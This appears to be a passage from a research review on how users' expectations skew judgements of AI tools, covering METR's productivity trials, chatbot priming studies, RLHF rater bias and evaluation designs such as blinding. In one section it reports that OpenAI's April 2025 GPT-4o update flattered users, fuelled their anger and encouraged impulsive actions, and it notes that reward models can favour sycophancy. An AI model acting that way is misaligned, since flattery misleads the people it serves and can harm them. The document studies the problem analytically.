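The best-known study of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 software developers who worked for $150 an hour on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years.

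Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers defined the tasks first, AI could not influence which tasks they chose. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They logged the time each task took, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for. At the end of the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

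| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers' estimate was wrong by 22 percentage points.

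The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they were wrong about the difference AI made.

The developers logged the measured times themselves, so these are also a kind of self-report. But it is easier to log how long a task took than to estimate how long it would have taken under other conditions. Any bias from believing that AI made them faster would probably have led developers to log too little time for the AI tasks, which would hide a slowdown. The AI tasks were also slightly harder, by chance. They took 34% longer in the raw data, and the researchers used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty, which reduced the figure to 19%.

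Some of the extra time may have gone into extra work, since developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. But the code they submitted was of similar quality with and without AI, and those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Four were that the developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and its code was unreliable (developers accepted less than 44% of it). The fifth was the developers' optimism about the AI. They were free not to use it, so a developer who judged it accurately could have avoided much of the slowdown. The researchers caution that the study was too small to establish any of these causes firmly.

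### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out longer pieces of work on their own. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they contributed more than 800 tasks. A coin flip again decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the pay was now $50 an hour. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and the new developers' time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

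The estimated effect for the original developers reversed, from 19% more time to 18% less. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate as essentially unchanged, but only its size is similar.

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half. The average saving is 35%, but if the developer holds back the second half, the experiment measures 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit.

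Agents also make time harder to measure. If an agent works for 40 minutes while the developer spends 10 minutes supervising it and 30 on something else, the developer could reasonably log either 10 minutes or 40.

The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their code very well, and it is probably out of date even for them. The finding that developers misjudged the effect by 39 percentage points is harder to update. In May 2026, METR said it knew of no other study that had compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure.

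METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) assigned every participant the same task, which was to speed up a script for training a model. Each person was randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, so people had less reason to refuse to take part, but the result doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

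### Better scores and wrong estimates

People can also misjudge how well they did when AI actually improved their performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem, and afterwards estimated how many they had solved. In a second study, one group used ChatGPT and another worked alone, and the researchers promised extra money for accurate estimates.

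| Group | Estimated score out of 20 | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 16.50 | 12.98 | 3.52 |
| Second study, with AI | 17.13 | 13.31 | 3.82 |
| Second study, without AI | 13.62 | 9.71 | 3.91 |

In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who worked alone overestimated their scores by as much as those who used AI. This weakens the claim in the title of Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which presents the research to the public. The researchers did find more overconfidence with AI in their first study, but they compared its participants with 3,543 people from an earlier study who, like them, had not been offered money for accuracy. In the second study, they excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only five from the other, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the remaining groups may differ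 in more than their use of AI.

People's estimates of their scores can be wrong even when the difference between groups' estimates accurately reflects the gain from AI. In the second study, the two groups' estimates differed by 3.51 points and their actual scores by 3.60. However, each person estimated only their own score, not the gain.

Participants in the first study also estimated how they would have scored alone. Their average estimate was 11.61, which implies that they thought ChatGPT had added 4.89 points. Compared with the earlier study's average of 9.45 without AI, ChatGPT added about 3.53 points. Participants therefore overestimated the gain by about 1.4 points. This was much less than they overestimated their scores, because they also overestimated how they would have done alone.

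Participants may have been judging ChatGPT's ability more than their own. Most described relying on it heavily, often by copying in the questions and accepting its answers. They thought it would have solved 17.74 problems by itself, but it averaged 13.65 in the researchers' tests.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared 704 people's predicted and actual scores on a six-point final test and found that they underestimated themselves. People without AI scored 0.93 points higher than they had predicted, and those with an ordinary AI assistant scored 0.53 points higher. The differences between the study's five groups were not statistically significant. AI therefore doesn't always make people overconfident, and whether they overestimate or underestimate themselves can depend on the test.

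### Surveys and activity logs

Surveys reach more people than experiments, but they often measure something different. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. For example, someone who uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten is ten times as fast at that task, but if they would not have made the chart without AI, their work may be hardly more valuable.

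Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or larger gain in value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. If so, this knowledge lowered their estimates, and may have made those estimates more accurate, even though their tools were the same.

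Some Anthropic employees gave much higher estimates, saying in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR called these polls very weak evidence. Using a benchmark index, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure the employees' error, because the first is about individual work and the second is about the whole company's progress. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's estimate. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

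Users can also be satisfied with a tool while reporting only modest gains from it. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) covers a survey of 2,898 engineers in which 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour. A company that used satisfaction to measure time saved would overestimate the benefit, even though the engineers had not.

The wording of a question can also hide harm. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of coding assistants, notes that a positively worded question may make a negative outcome look neutral. For example, people whom AI slowed down and people it didn't affect would both disagree with the survey statement "AI made me more productive".

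Judging by activity logs, many developers are right to think they code faster with AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the firms' output of finished software rose less. When developers used agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code and asked for revisions more often. *Vibe Coding* reports a similar pattern among 22,000 developers, whose individual gains persisted while review times and bugs grew several times faster. A developer who reports a gain may therefore be describing their own work accurately without seeing the extra work for a colleague.

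### Why people misread their own gains

Nate Rush, one of the researchers on METR's trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain why developers thought they were faster when they were slower.

One likely reason is that easier work feels faster. Screen recordings from the trial show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. This may be less tiring than programming, so an hour of it may seem shorter. Some developers said AI made the work less effortful, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown. The reduced effort could also explain why developers in the follow-up avoided tasks without AI, since people may want to keep a tool that makes work more pleasant even if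 it saves no time. One developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Fluent writing can also hide mistakes. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) explains that difficulty normally prompts people to check their work, and that instant, fluent answers remove this prompt. Participants in the first logic study were on average 82% confident in their correct answers and 77% in their wrong ones, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The gap was also small for people who worked without AI in the second study, so AI's fluency cannot be the whole explanation.

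A finished piece of work also reveals less about a person's ability when AI has helped to produce it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives the example of a novice who hands in an essay that looks like an expert's and may take its quality as a sign of their own skill. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students may give high ratings to features of AI tutors that stop them learning, such as immediate answers. This argument draws on older research into how students misjudge their learning, so it still has to be tested by comparing ratings of AI tutors with later exam results.

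People who use AI for a task never see how the same task would have gone without it. A developer who finishes in two hours has to guess how long it would otherwise have taken, and may base that guess on what they already believed about AI. In METR's trial, the developers' final estimate of AI's effect on their speed was four percentage points away from their forecast but 39 away from the measured effect, which suggests that using the tools taught them very little about that effect.

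### A wrong estimate and a moving rating

Misjudging how much a system helps is different from changing a rating when the system has stayed the same. Suppose a tool saves 10% of people's time but they think it saves 30%. A better version saves 15%, and they think it saves 35%. Their estimates are 20 points too high both times, but they are right about the improvement. Now suppose that an advertising campaign for the first version instead raises their estimate from 30% to 40%. Only the advertising case is evidence of an expectation effect, because the estimate rose while the tool still saved 10%.

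Expectations may also have caused the original 20-point error, but comparing felt and measured help cannot show whether they did. Unlike the researchers who used sham systems, METR varied only developers' access to AI, not what they had heard about it, so its trial cannot show how much of the 39-point gap came from their expectations.

Either problem can mislead a team that relies on user feedback. For example, people using an AI assistant might spend 40 minutes writing each report and 20 checking it. An update then drafts more of the text, which cuts the writing to 25 minutes, but its mistakes are harder to find, so checking takes 35. The total is still an hour, the reports are no better, and checking is as tiring as writing.

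The team asks 200 users about the update. The users remember how quickly the draft appeared, and 150 say the update saves them time, an average of 15 minutes. The team releases it and announces that three quarters of users now work faster, but in fact none do. Users could have accurately answered a question about the writing stage alone, but the team needed to know how long the whole report took.

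## How altered judgements reach the system

A user's opinion of an AI system can change what the system produces in two ways. Within a conversation, people who distrust a chatbot write to it differently, which can change its replies. The model's weights stay the same, and the effect usually ends with the conversation. People also rate answers, and companies use the ratings to train models and decide which ones to release. This takes longer, but training changes the weights, so the effect can reach everyone who uses the new model, including people who never shared the original opinion.

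### Through the conversation

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a suspicious remark at the start can influence many later replies. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in 310 people who tried a mental health chatbot for up to half an hour (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*). About half talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the rest to ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows fixed rules.

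Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* describes an experiment in which participants first read one of three randomly assigned statements about a chatbot. One group read that it had no motives and simply completed text, another that it had empathy, and the third that it was manipulative and would be nice only to sell a service. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7.

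| Average rating | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3: effective at giving advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| ELIZA: empathetic | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| ELIZA: effective at giving advice | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

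With GPT-3, the statement significantly affected all three ratings. Compared with the neutral statement, the caring one mainly raised ratings of empathy and effectiveness, while the manipulative one mainly lowered ratings of trust. None of the differences for ELIZA were significant.

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told it had no motives and 44% of those told it was manipulative. These shares are hard to reconcile with the averages in the study's supplementary tables, which imply that only 16 of the 160 GPT-3 users and 17 of the 150 ELIZA users thought their chatbot was manipulative. Even if all 33 had been told so, they would make up at most a third of the roughly 100 people who were. By either count, most people told the chatbot was manipulative did not believe it.

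The researchers also used two programs, VADER and TextBlob, to score how positive or negative each message was. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot manipulative, both sides of the conversation became more negative as it went on, according to both programs. Among those who thought it caring, the chatbot's messages became more positive according to TextBlob, though the trend in VADER's scores narrowly missed statistical significance. Those users' messages showed no trend. With ELIZA, the tone of the two sides did not change together in any group.

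Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which the user's belief changes their messages, the messages change the system's replies, and the replies confirm the belief. The evidence for a downward loop is weak, and even weaker for an upward one. The downward trend comes from about 16 conversations, and the analysis seems to treat some 400 messages from each side as independent. A message's position in the conversation explained only about 3% of the variation in users' tone.

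The direction of cause is also unclear, because the researchers grouped the conversations by what people believed afterwards, not by the statement they had read. A bad conversation may have led someone to decide that the chatbot was manipulative. The user and the chatbot could also both have become more negative because the user had started to describe a painful problem. Comparing tone between the randomly assigned groups would deal with the first possibility. To test the second, researchers could describe the same problem to the model in friendly and in suspicious wording, and compare the replies.

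The contrast with ELIZA fits the idea of a loop, since ELIZA is much less able to adapt to a user's tone. But the statements also failed to give ELIZA's users different beliefs about it. Judging by the averages, about 118 of the 150 thought it had no motive, and users strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if people firmly believed that a rule-based program was caring or manipulative.

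If users' expectations also changed the system's replies, their ratings would be harder to interpret. GPT-3 users who expected a caring chatbot may have rated equally good replies more highly, or they may have written in a friendlier way and received better replies. To find out which, researchers could ask people who had not read any of the statements about the chatbot to rate the saved conversations.

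### Keeping or rejecting what the AI suggests

Users' beliefs about an AI system can also affect the finished work by changing what they do with its replies. OwnYourAI's *CreAltive Collaboration?*, an AI vendor's summary of a 2025 study by Bangerl, Disch and colleagues, describes pairs listing unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork. Pairs who could use ChatGPT-4 rejected 59% of its ideas, and misjudging its creativity was associated with producing fewer ideas. Overall, pairs with ChatGPT produced about as many ideas as pairs without AI but described them in less detail, even though ChatGPT's ideas had been more detailed than people's in an earlier test.

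Here the belief mattered after the AI had answered, when the pairs decided which ideas to keep. But the researchers did not assign the beliefs, and the pairs may have been right to reject many of the ideas, since some seemed unoriginal or impractical, according to the summary.

Participants in Morabito and colleagues' study gave more orders to a model they had been told was strong, and they also kept more of its wording. On the acronym task, the oversold group's entries were about twice as close to the chatbot's wording as the undersold group's (0.32 against 0.17, where 1 means identical). Most of the oversold group had weaker models, so the description may not be the only cause.

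### How users' prompts change over the years

Users also revise their ideas about AI over longer periods. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were less polite and more fragmentary, and the largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the system to work it out. Šekrst and Karlić infer that users now expect the system to understand them with less explanation, though the two sets of prompts may also come from different people with different needs.

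Someone who has learned to write short prompts for a newer model may get worse answers from an older one, even if the older model has not changed. They would be wrong to conclude that the model had become worse, because the shorter prompts caused the worse answers. This could explain some of the rise in rejections on Chatbot Arena.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses chat logs to show that users' wording had settled by their last sessions with GPT-3.5. When they moved to GPT-4, their wording changed about as much as a new user's does in early sessions. They knew they were using a new model, but they were also getting different replies, so the logs don't show how much of the change came from the model's name and how much from its replies.

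### From a rating to a reward

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a common version, raters read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score *R* that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*R_A* − *R_B*)))

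The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write the kind that score well. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a preference label records which answer somebody preferred but not why.

Suppose raters compare a flagship model that uses a lot of headings with a little-known model that writes plain paragraphs. They choose each model's answers half the time when the names are hidden, but choose the flagship's 60% of the time when the names are shown. The reward model receives the answers without the names, so it can predict this preference only from the text. It gives answers with headings a reward about 0.41 higher, the gap that predicts a 60% preference. A chatbot trained with this reward model then uses more headings, even for users who have never heard of the flagship.

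The reward model learns raters' bias towards the flagship's name only because that name is correlated with a style. If researchers assigned names to answers at random, the flagship's name would appear equally often on both styles. Raters would still favour the name, but nothing in the text would predict that preference, so the bias would mostly become noise in the training data.

The size of the effect also depends on how large the real preference is. In a study by Parshakov and colleagues, readers chose AI answers over human ones 71% of the time without labels and 67% with them. In the equation, this narrows the AI answers' lead from 0.90 to 0.71. A reward model trained on the labelled votes would still favour the AI answers, but their lead would be about a fifth smaller.

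A leaderboard uses nearly the same equation, with one rating for each model instead of one for each answer. Chatbot Arena's blind votes mostly exclude the effect of names, but a change in voters' standards can still affect the ratings. When Chen and colleagues calculated ratings, they counted a "both are bad" vote, like a tie, as half a win for each model. Suppose model A wins 40 of 100 votes, model B wins 20, and the other 40 are ties or "both are bad". A's score is 60%, which puts it about 70 rating points ahead. If voters become stricter, so that A wins 30, B wins 15 and 55 go to neither, A's lead shrinks to about 53 points, even though it still wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner.

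Leaderboard votes can influence which model a buyer chooses. They don't change a model's weights by themselves, but a developer who wants a higher ranking has a reason to train the next model on whatever voters reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback contributing to a worse model is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

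OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

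Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users before launch, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user results.

This is good evidence that users' judgements can change a model for everyone, but weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs data in particular. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that the feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Its account includes no results for a version trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much difference that data made.

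The case does not show that an expectation effect influenced the model. People tend to rate flattering answers more highly, and these answers were more flattering, so users could have rated them higher whatever they expected. OpenAI also did not actively announce the update, so most users had no description of it to shape their expectations. Their general opinion of ChatGPT may have affected how often they pressed thumbs-up, but it would have done so for both flattering and unflattering answers.

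### Combining labels from different years

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are absolute judgements, and Chen and colleagues warn that a company that combines ratings from different years is combining judgements made by different standards.

Stricter rating does little harm if the mix of answers has stayed the same, because it lowers the scores of every kind of answer and training depends on relative scores. It causes problems when the mix has changed too. In an invented example, raters accept 85% of answers in 2023 and 75% in 2024, and they favour neither brief nor detailed answers in either year.

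| | Accepted in 2023 | Accepted in 2024 | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answers | 340 of 400 (85%) | 75 of 100 (75%) | 415 of 500 (83%) |
| Detailed answers | 85 of 100 (85%) | 300 of 400 (75%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |

A reward model trained on all 1,000 labels would learn to score brief answers higher, because most of them came from the more lenient year. If newer models write in more detail, training would push the chatbot back towards the older style. Combining the labels could also hide a real preference for detail. If raters had accepted detailed answers two percentage points more often than brief ones in each year, brief answers would still have the higher overall acceptance rate, at 83% to 79%.

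Asking people to choose between two answers largely avoids this problem. Whether a company should correct older absolute labels depends on its goal. A company that wants to satisfy today's users may prefer recent labels as they are, but one that wants a fixed standard of quality has to allow for the change. Chen and colleagues did not train a model on their data, so the harm to training is an inference from the votes.

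### How far researchers have followed the effect

Experiments with descriptions and source labels have shown that beliefs can change ratings. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked labels suggested by an AI, a task closer to producing training data. Those with more negative attitudes to AI corrected more of the suggestions, including some that were right, but were more accurate overall. Those with more positive attitudes accepted more wrong ones. Participants already held these attitudes, however, so other differences between the groups could explain the results.

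Separate evidence suggests that reward models pick up unwanted patterns and can exaggerate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features that should not make an answer better had an average correlation of 0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The models therefore favoured features that people slightly disliked, which the researchers attribute to small imbalances in the training data. Reward models might exaggerate a small bias from raters' beliefs in the same way, but the study did not vary what raters believed.

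*From Constitutions to Control* reports a similar problem when the rater is an AI. Gemma, a language model from Google, chose between answers using written principles that discourage sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

Other researchers have described the whole process by which changes in a rater could affect the trained model, but have not tested it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state while they work distort their labels, and whether the distortion carries over to the trained model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lists framing among the biases that affect preferences, and proposes giving less weight to choices that a rater probably made less rationally.

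The closest experiment is in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which changed raters' instructions and screens to improve the reward function learned from their choices. This links a change in how people judge to what a system learns. But the raters compared sequences of actions, not chatbot answers, and the researchers did not change the raters' beliefs about an AI's quality.

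No published study appears to have traced an expectation effect from a person's belief to a trained model. Researchers could test for this by having two groups choose between the same saved answers, with only one group seeing the models' names. They would train a reward model on each group's choices, use the two reward models to train identical copies of a chatbot, and ask new people to compare the resulting chatbots blind. The names would have to be the true ones, or at least each go with a consistent style of answer. If the names were shuffled, as in a label swap, they would not match any style, and the two chatbots could come out almost the same even if the raters were strongly biased.

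## How an evaluation can separate the judge from the system

Suppose a company announces a new version of its chatbot, and the average user rating rises. The new model, the announcement or both could have caused the rise. To find out which, researchers can randomly give people either the old version or the new one, and tell half of each group that they have the other version.

| Version people used | Told it was the old version | Told it was the new version |
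|---|---|---|
| Old | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| New | 5.3 | 6.0 |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of the system, and comparing the columns gives the effect of the belief:

system = ((5.3 − 5.0) + (6.0 − 5.6)) / 2 = 0.35

belief = ((5.6 − 5.0) + (6.0 − 5.3)) / 2 = 0.65

Together they account for the full one-point gain the company saw at launch, so only about a third of that gain came from the better model.

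The new model adds 0.3 points when people think it is the old one and 0.4 when they know it is new. This 0.1-point difference is called an interaction, and the averages above split it equally between system and belief. Interactions are hard to measure. With 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error is about 0.24 points for each main effect and 0.47 for the interaction.

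Medical researchers call this the balanced placebo design, and have long used it to study alcohol, caffeine and nicotine. In *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) used it to test whether the effect of a drug and the effect of believing one has received it add up. They gave each of 46 volunteers four painful injections of salt water in the jaw, two of which contained the painkiller lidocaine. The researchers described one injection with lidocaine and one without it as containing a strong painkiller.

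On the study's scale, which combines how much the injection hurt and for how long, hidden lidocaine reduced pain by about 4,650 points and belief alone by about 1,630. If these effects added up, the two together would have reduced pain by about 6,280 points, but the actual reduction was 5,455. Comparing only the two injections described as painkillers would put lidocaine's effect at about 3,830 points, 18% less than when people didn't know they had received it. The shortfall only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), but it is a reason to test all four groups instead of assuming that the effects add up.

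The chatbot experiment by Morabito and colleagues was a larger version of this design, but their analysis combined the effect of the description with the effect of the real tier. Comparing participants by the tier they read about would separate these effects better using the same data, because each described tier covers the same mix of real models.

### An update that changes nothing

A simpler test uses only the top row of the table. The company keeps the old version, tells a random half of the participants that it has just updated the system, and compares the two halves' ratings. In the example, believing in this sham update raises the old version's rating by 0.6 points, from 5.0 to 5.6.

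*Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* describes the medical equivalent, in which everyone gets a placebo but half are told that it is the drug. This is the most common design in current placebo research, partly because researchers don't need approval for a drug study. However, the experimenters usually know that nobody is getting the drug, and they may give this away. A company can avoid this problem by having the software show the announcement.

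The half that sees no announcement is essential. If the company told everyone about the update and compared ratings before and after, a change in standards or a news story about AI could move the ratings too. The company also has to keep the model and its settings fixed for both halves.

A silent update does the reverse, changing the model for a random half of users without telling anyone. In the example, it raises the rating from 5.0 to 5.3. Neither test shows how people respond when a better model and an announcement come together, as they do at a real launch.

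### Hiding the name

Researchers who only want to know which system is better can hide the systems' names from everyone. The best evidence that such blinding matters comes from medicine. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combines 21 trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same outcome, mostly in the same patients. Only one set knew who had received the treatment.

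Assessors who knew which patients had received the treatment judged its results more favourably, exaggerating its odds ratio by 36% on average (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%). For example, blinded assessors might judge that 50 of 100 untreated patients and 44 of 100 treated patients failed to recover. With a 36% exaggeration, unblinded assessors would judge that only about 33 of the treated patients failed to recover.

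The two sets of assessors still agreed on 78% of patients in the typical trial, and changing the verdicts on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. So a team that evaluates chatbots can't rule out bias by showing that its raters mostly agree, because a few verdicts biased towards the same system can change the result.

Later reviews disagree about the size of the bias. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled three studies that made comparisons within the same trials and estimated the bias at 14%. They also report one study that compared different trials, adjusted for the trials' other weaknesses, and found no clear bias from unblinded assessors. Comparisons within a trial are more convincing because separate trials can differ in many ways besides blinding.

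People who rate a chatbot they have used are more like patients reporting their own pain than like outside assessors. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) reports that treatment effects were exaggerated by 64% when unblinded patients reported their own outcomes and by 31% when unblinded assessors judged subjective ones. The figure for patients is less certain, but it suggests that hiding the system's name from users matters at least as much as hiding it from outside raters. Language models used as judges need blinding too, because names also affect their scores.

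Blinding can fail because raters may recognise a model by its style even when they can't see its name. A person who uses one chatbot every day may know its usual phrases, its headings or the way it ends an answer. Researchers can check for this by asking raters to guess which system they saw. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors*, a review of medical studies, describes a trial in which LeLaurin and colleagues asked assessors to guess which group participants were in. The guesses were related to the participants' true groups, possibly because participants had made revealing remarks.

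If 100 raters guess at random which of two chatbots wrote an answer, usually between 40 and 60 will be right, so 70 correct guesses would suggest that the blinding had failed. But raters may also guess correctly without recognising the chatbot, if they assume that the better answer came from the more famous model and it did. Asking raters for the reasons behind their guesses helps to distinguish recognition from assumption.

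Researchers can make models harder to recognise by giving all answers the same length and layout. This can also remove qualities that people value, as it did in the blind test of GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Running the comparison both with and without the original formatting would be safer.

### When people know they are using AI

Blinding is harder when the question is whether an AI assistant helps at all, because people can usually tell whether they have one. In *Evaluating Interactive AI*, Villa, Welsch and Denisova (2024) proposed a workshop to teach researchers how to add placebo controls to user studies. One option is to add a group that uses a sham system. That group's ratings show how much of the assistant's apparent benefit can come from belief alone.

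Since a sham chatbot is hard to build, researchers may need to use an active control or measure expectations directly, the two alternatives that von Felten and colleagues suggest. An active control is another working system, such as an older model. Researchers introduce both systems in the same way so that people expect the same of each. The comparison then shows how much better the new model is than the old one, but not how much either helps compared with working alone.

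**Measuring expectations.** Researchers can ask people before use how good they expect the system to be, then adjust the ratings for their answers:

rating = *a* + *b* × (1 for the new version, 0 for the old) + *c* × expectation

Here *b* is the difference in rating between versions among people with the same expectations, and *c* is the change in rating that goes with one more point of expectation. Suppose the launch raised expectations by one point and each point actually raises the rating by 0.65. The adjustment should then reduce the launch gain from 1.0 to 0.35, as in the four-group experiment.

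In practice, the adjustment will probably remove too little of the announcement's effect. People answer questions about their expectations inconsistently, and if only 60% of the variation in their answers within each group reflects real differences in expectation, the estimate of *c* will be about 0.39 instead of 0.65. The adjusted gain would then be 0.61, which still includes part of the announcement's effect. The adjustment can also remove too much, since people who expect a lot may give high ratings to everything. It is therefore a weaker control than assigning the description at random, but a company can use it at a real launch without misleading anyone.

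Researchers can also measure outcomes that don't depend on opinion, such as time, errors or whether a program works. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of medical research, reports no average bias from unblinded assessors in studies that pooled objective and subjective outcomes, but clear bias for subjective outcomes alone.

Objective measures can miss much of what matters. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that software maintainers would have rejected many AI-written fixes that passed a benchmark's automated tests. Objective measures also don't remove every effect of belief. Someone who expects a strong model may check its work less carefully, which can cause real errors.

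### Correcting ratings collected over months

None of these methods stops raters from becoming stricter over time. A company can correct for this by re-anchoring its ratings, which means measuring how much raters' scores for unchanged items have shifted and removing that shift from the product's ratings.

The company saves a set of prompts and answers as references. Each month it mixes them with the product's new answers, without telling raters which are which. It then calculates how much acceptance of the references has changed since the first month and subtracts that change from the product's result. The table shows an invented example.

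| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers accepted | 80% | 75% | 71% |
| Product's answers accepted | 84% | 82% | 78% |
| Shift in the references since January | 0 points | −5 points | −9 points |
| Product after re-anchoring | 84% | 87% | 87% |

The product's acceptance rate fell by six points, from 84% to 78%, but acceptance of the unchanged answers fell by nine. By January's standard, the product's rate would have been 87% (78 + 9), an improvement of three points.

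The corrected estimate includes sampling error from both the product ratings and the reference ratings. With 400 independent ratings of each per month, the three-point improvement has a margin of error of about eight points. With 4,000 of each per month, the margin is about 2.5 points, so the improvement would be distinguishable from zero.

Chen and colleagues tested re-anchoring on 18 frozen models in Chatbot Arena, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that shift from the votes on its own pairs. If a model's own votes helped set the correction, the correction could hide a real change in that model.

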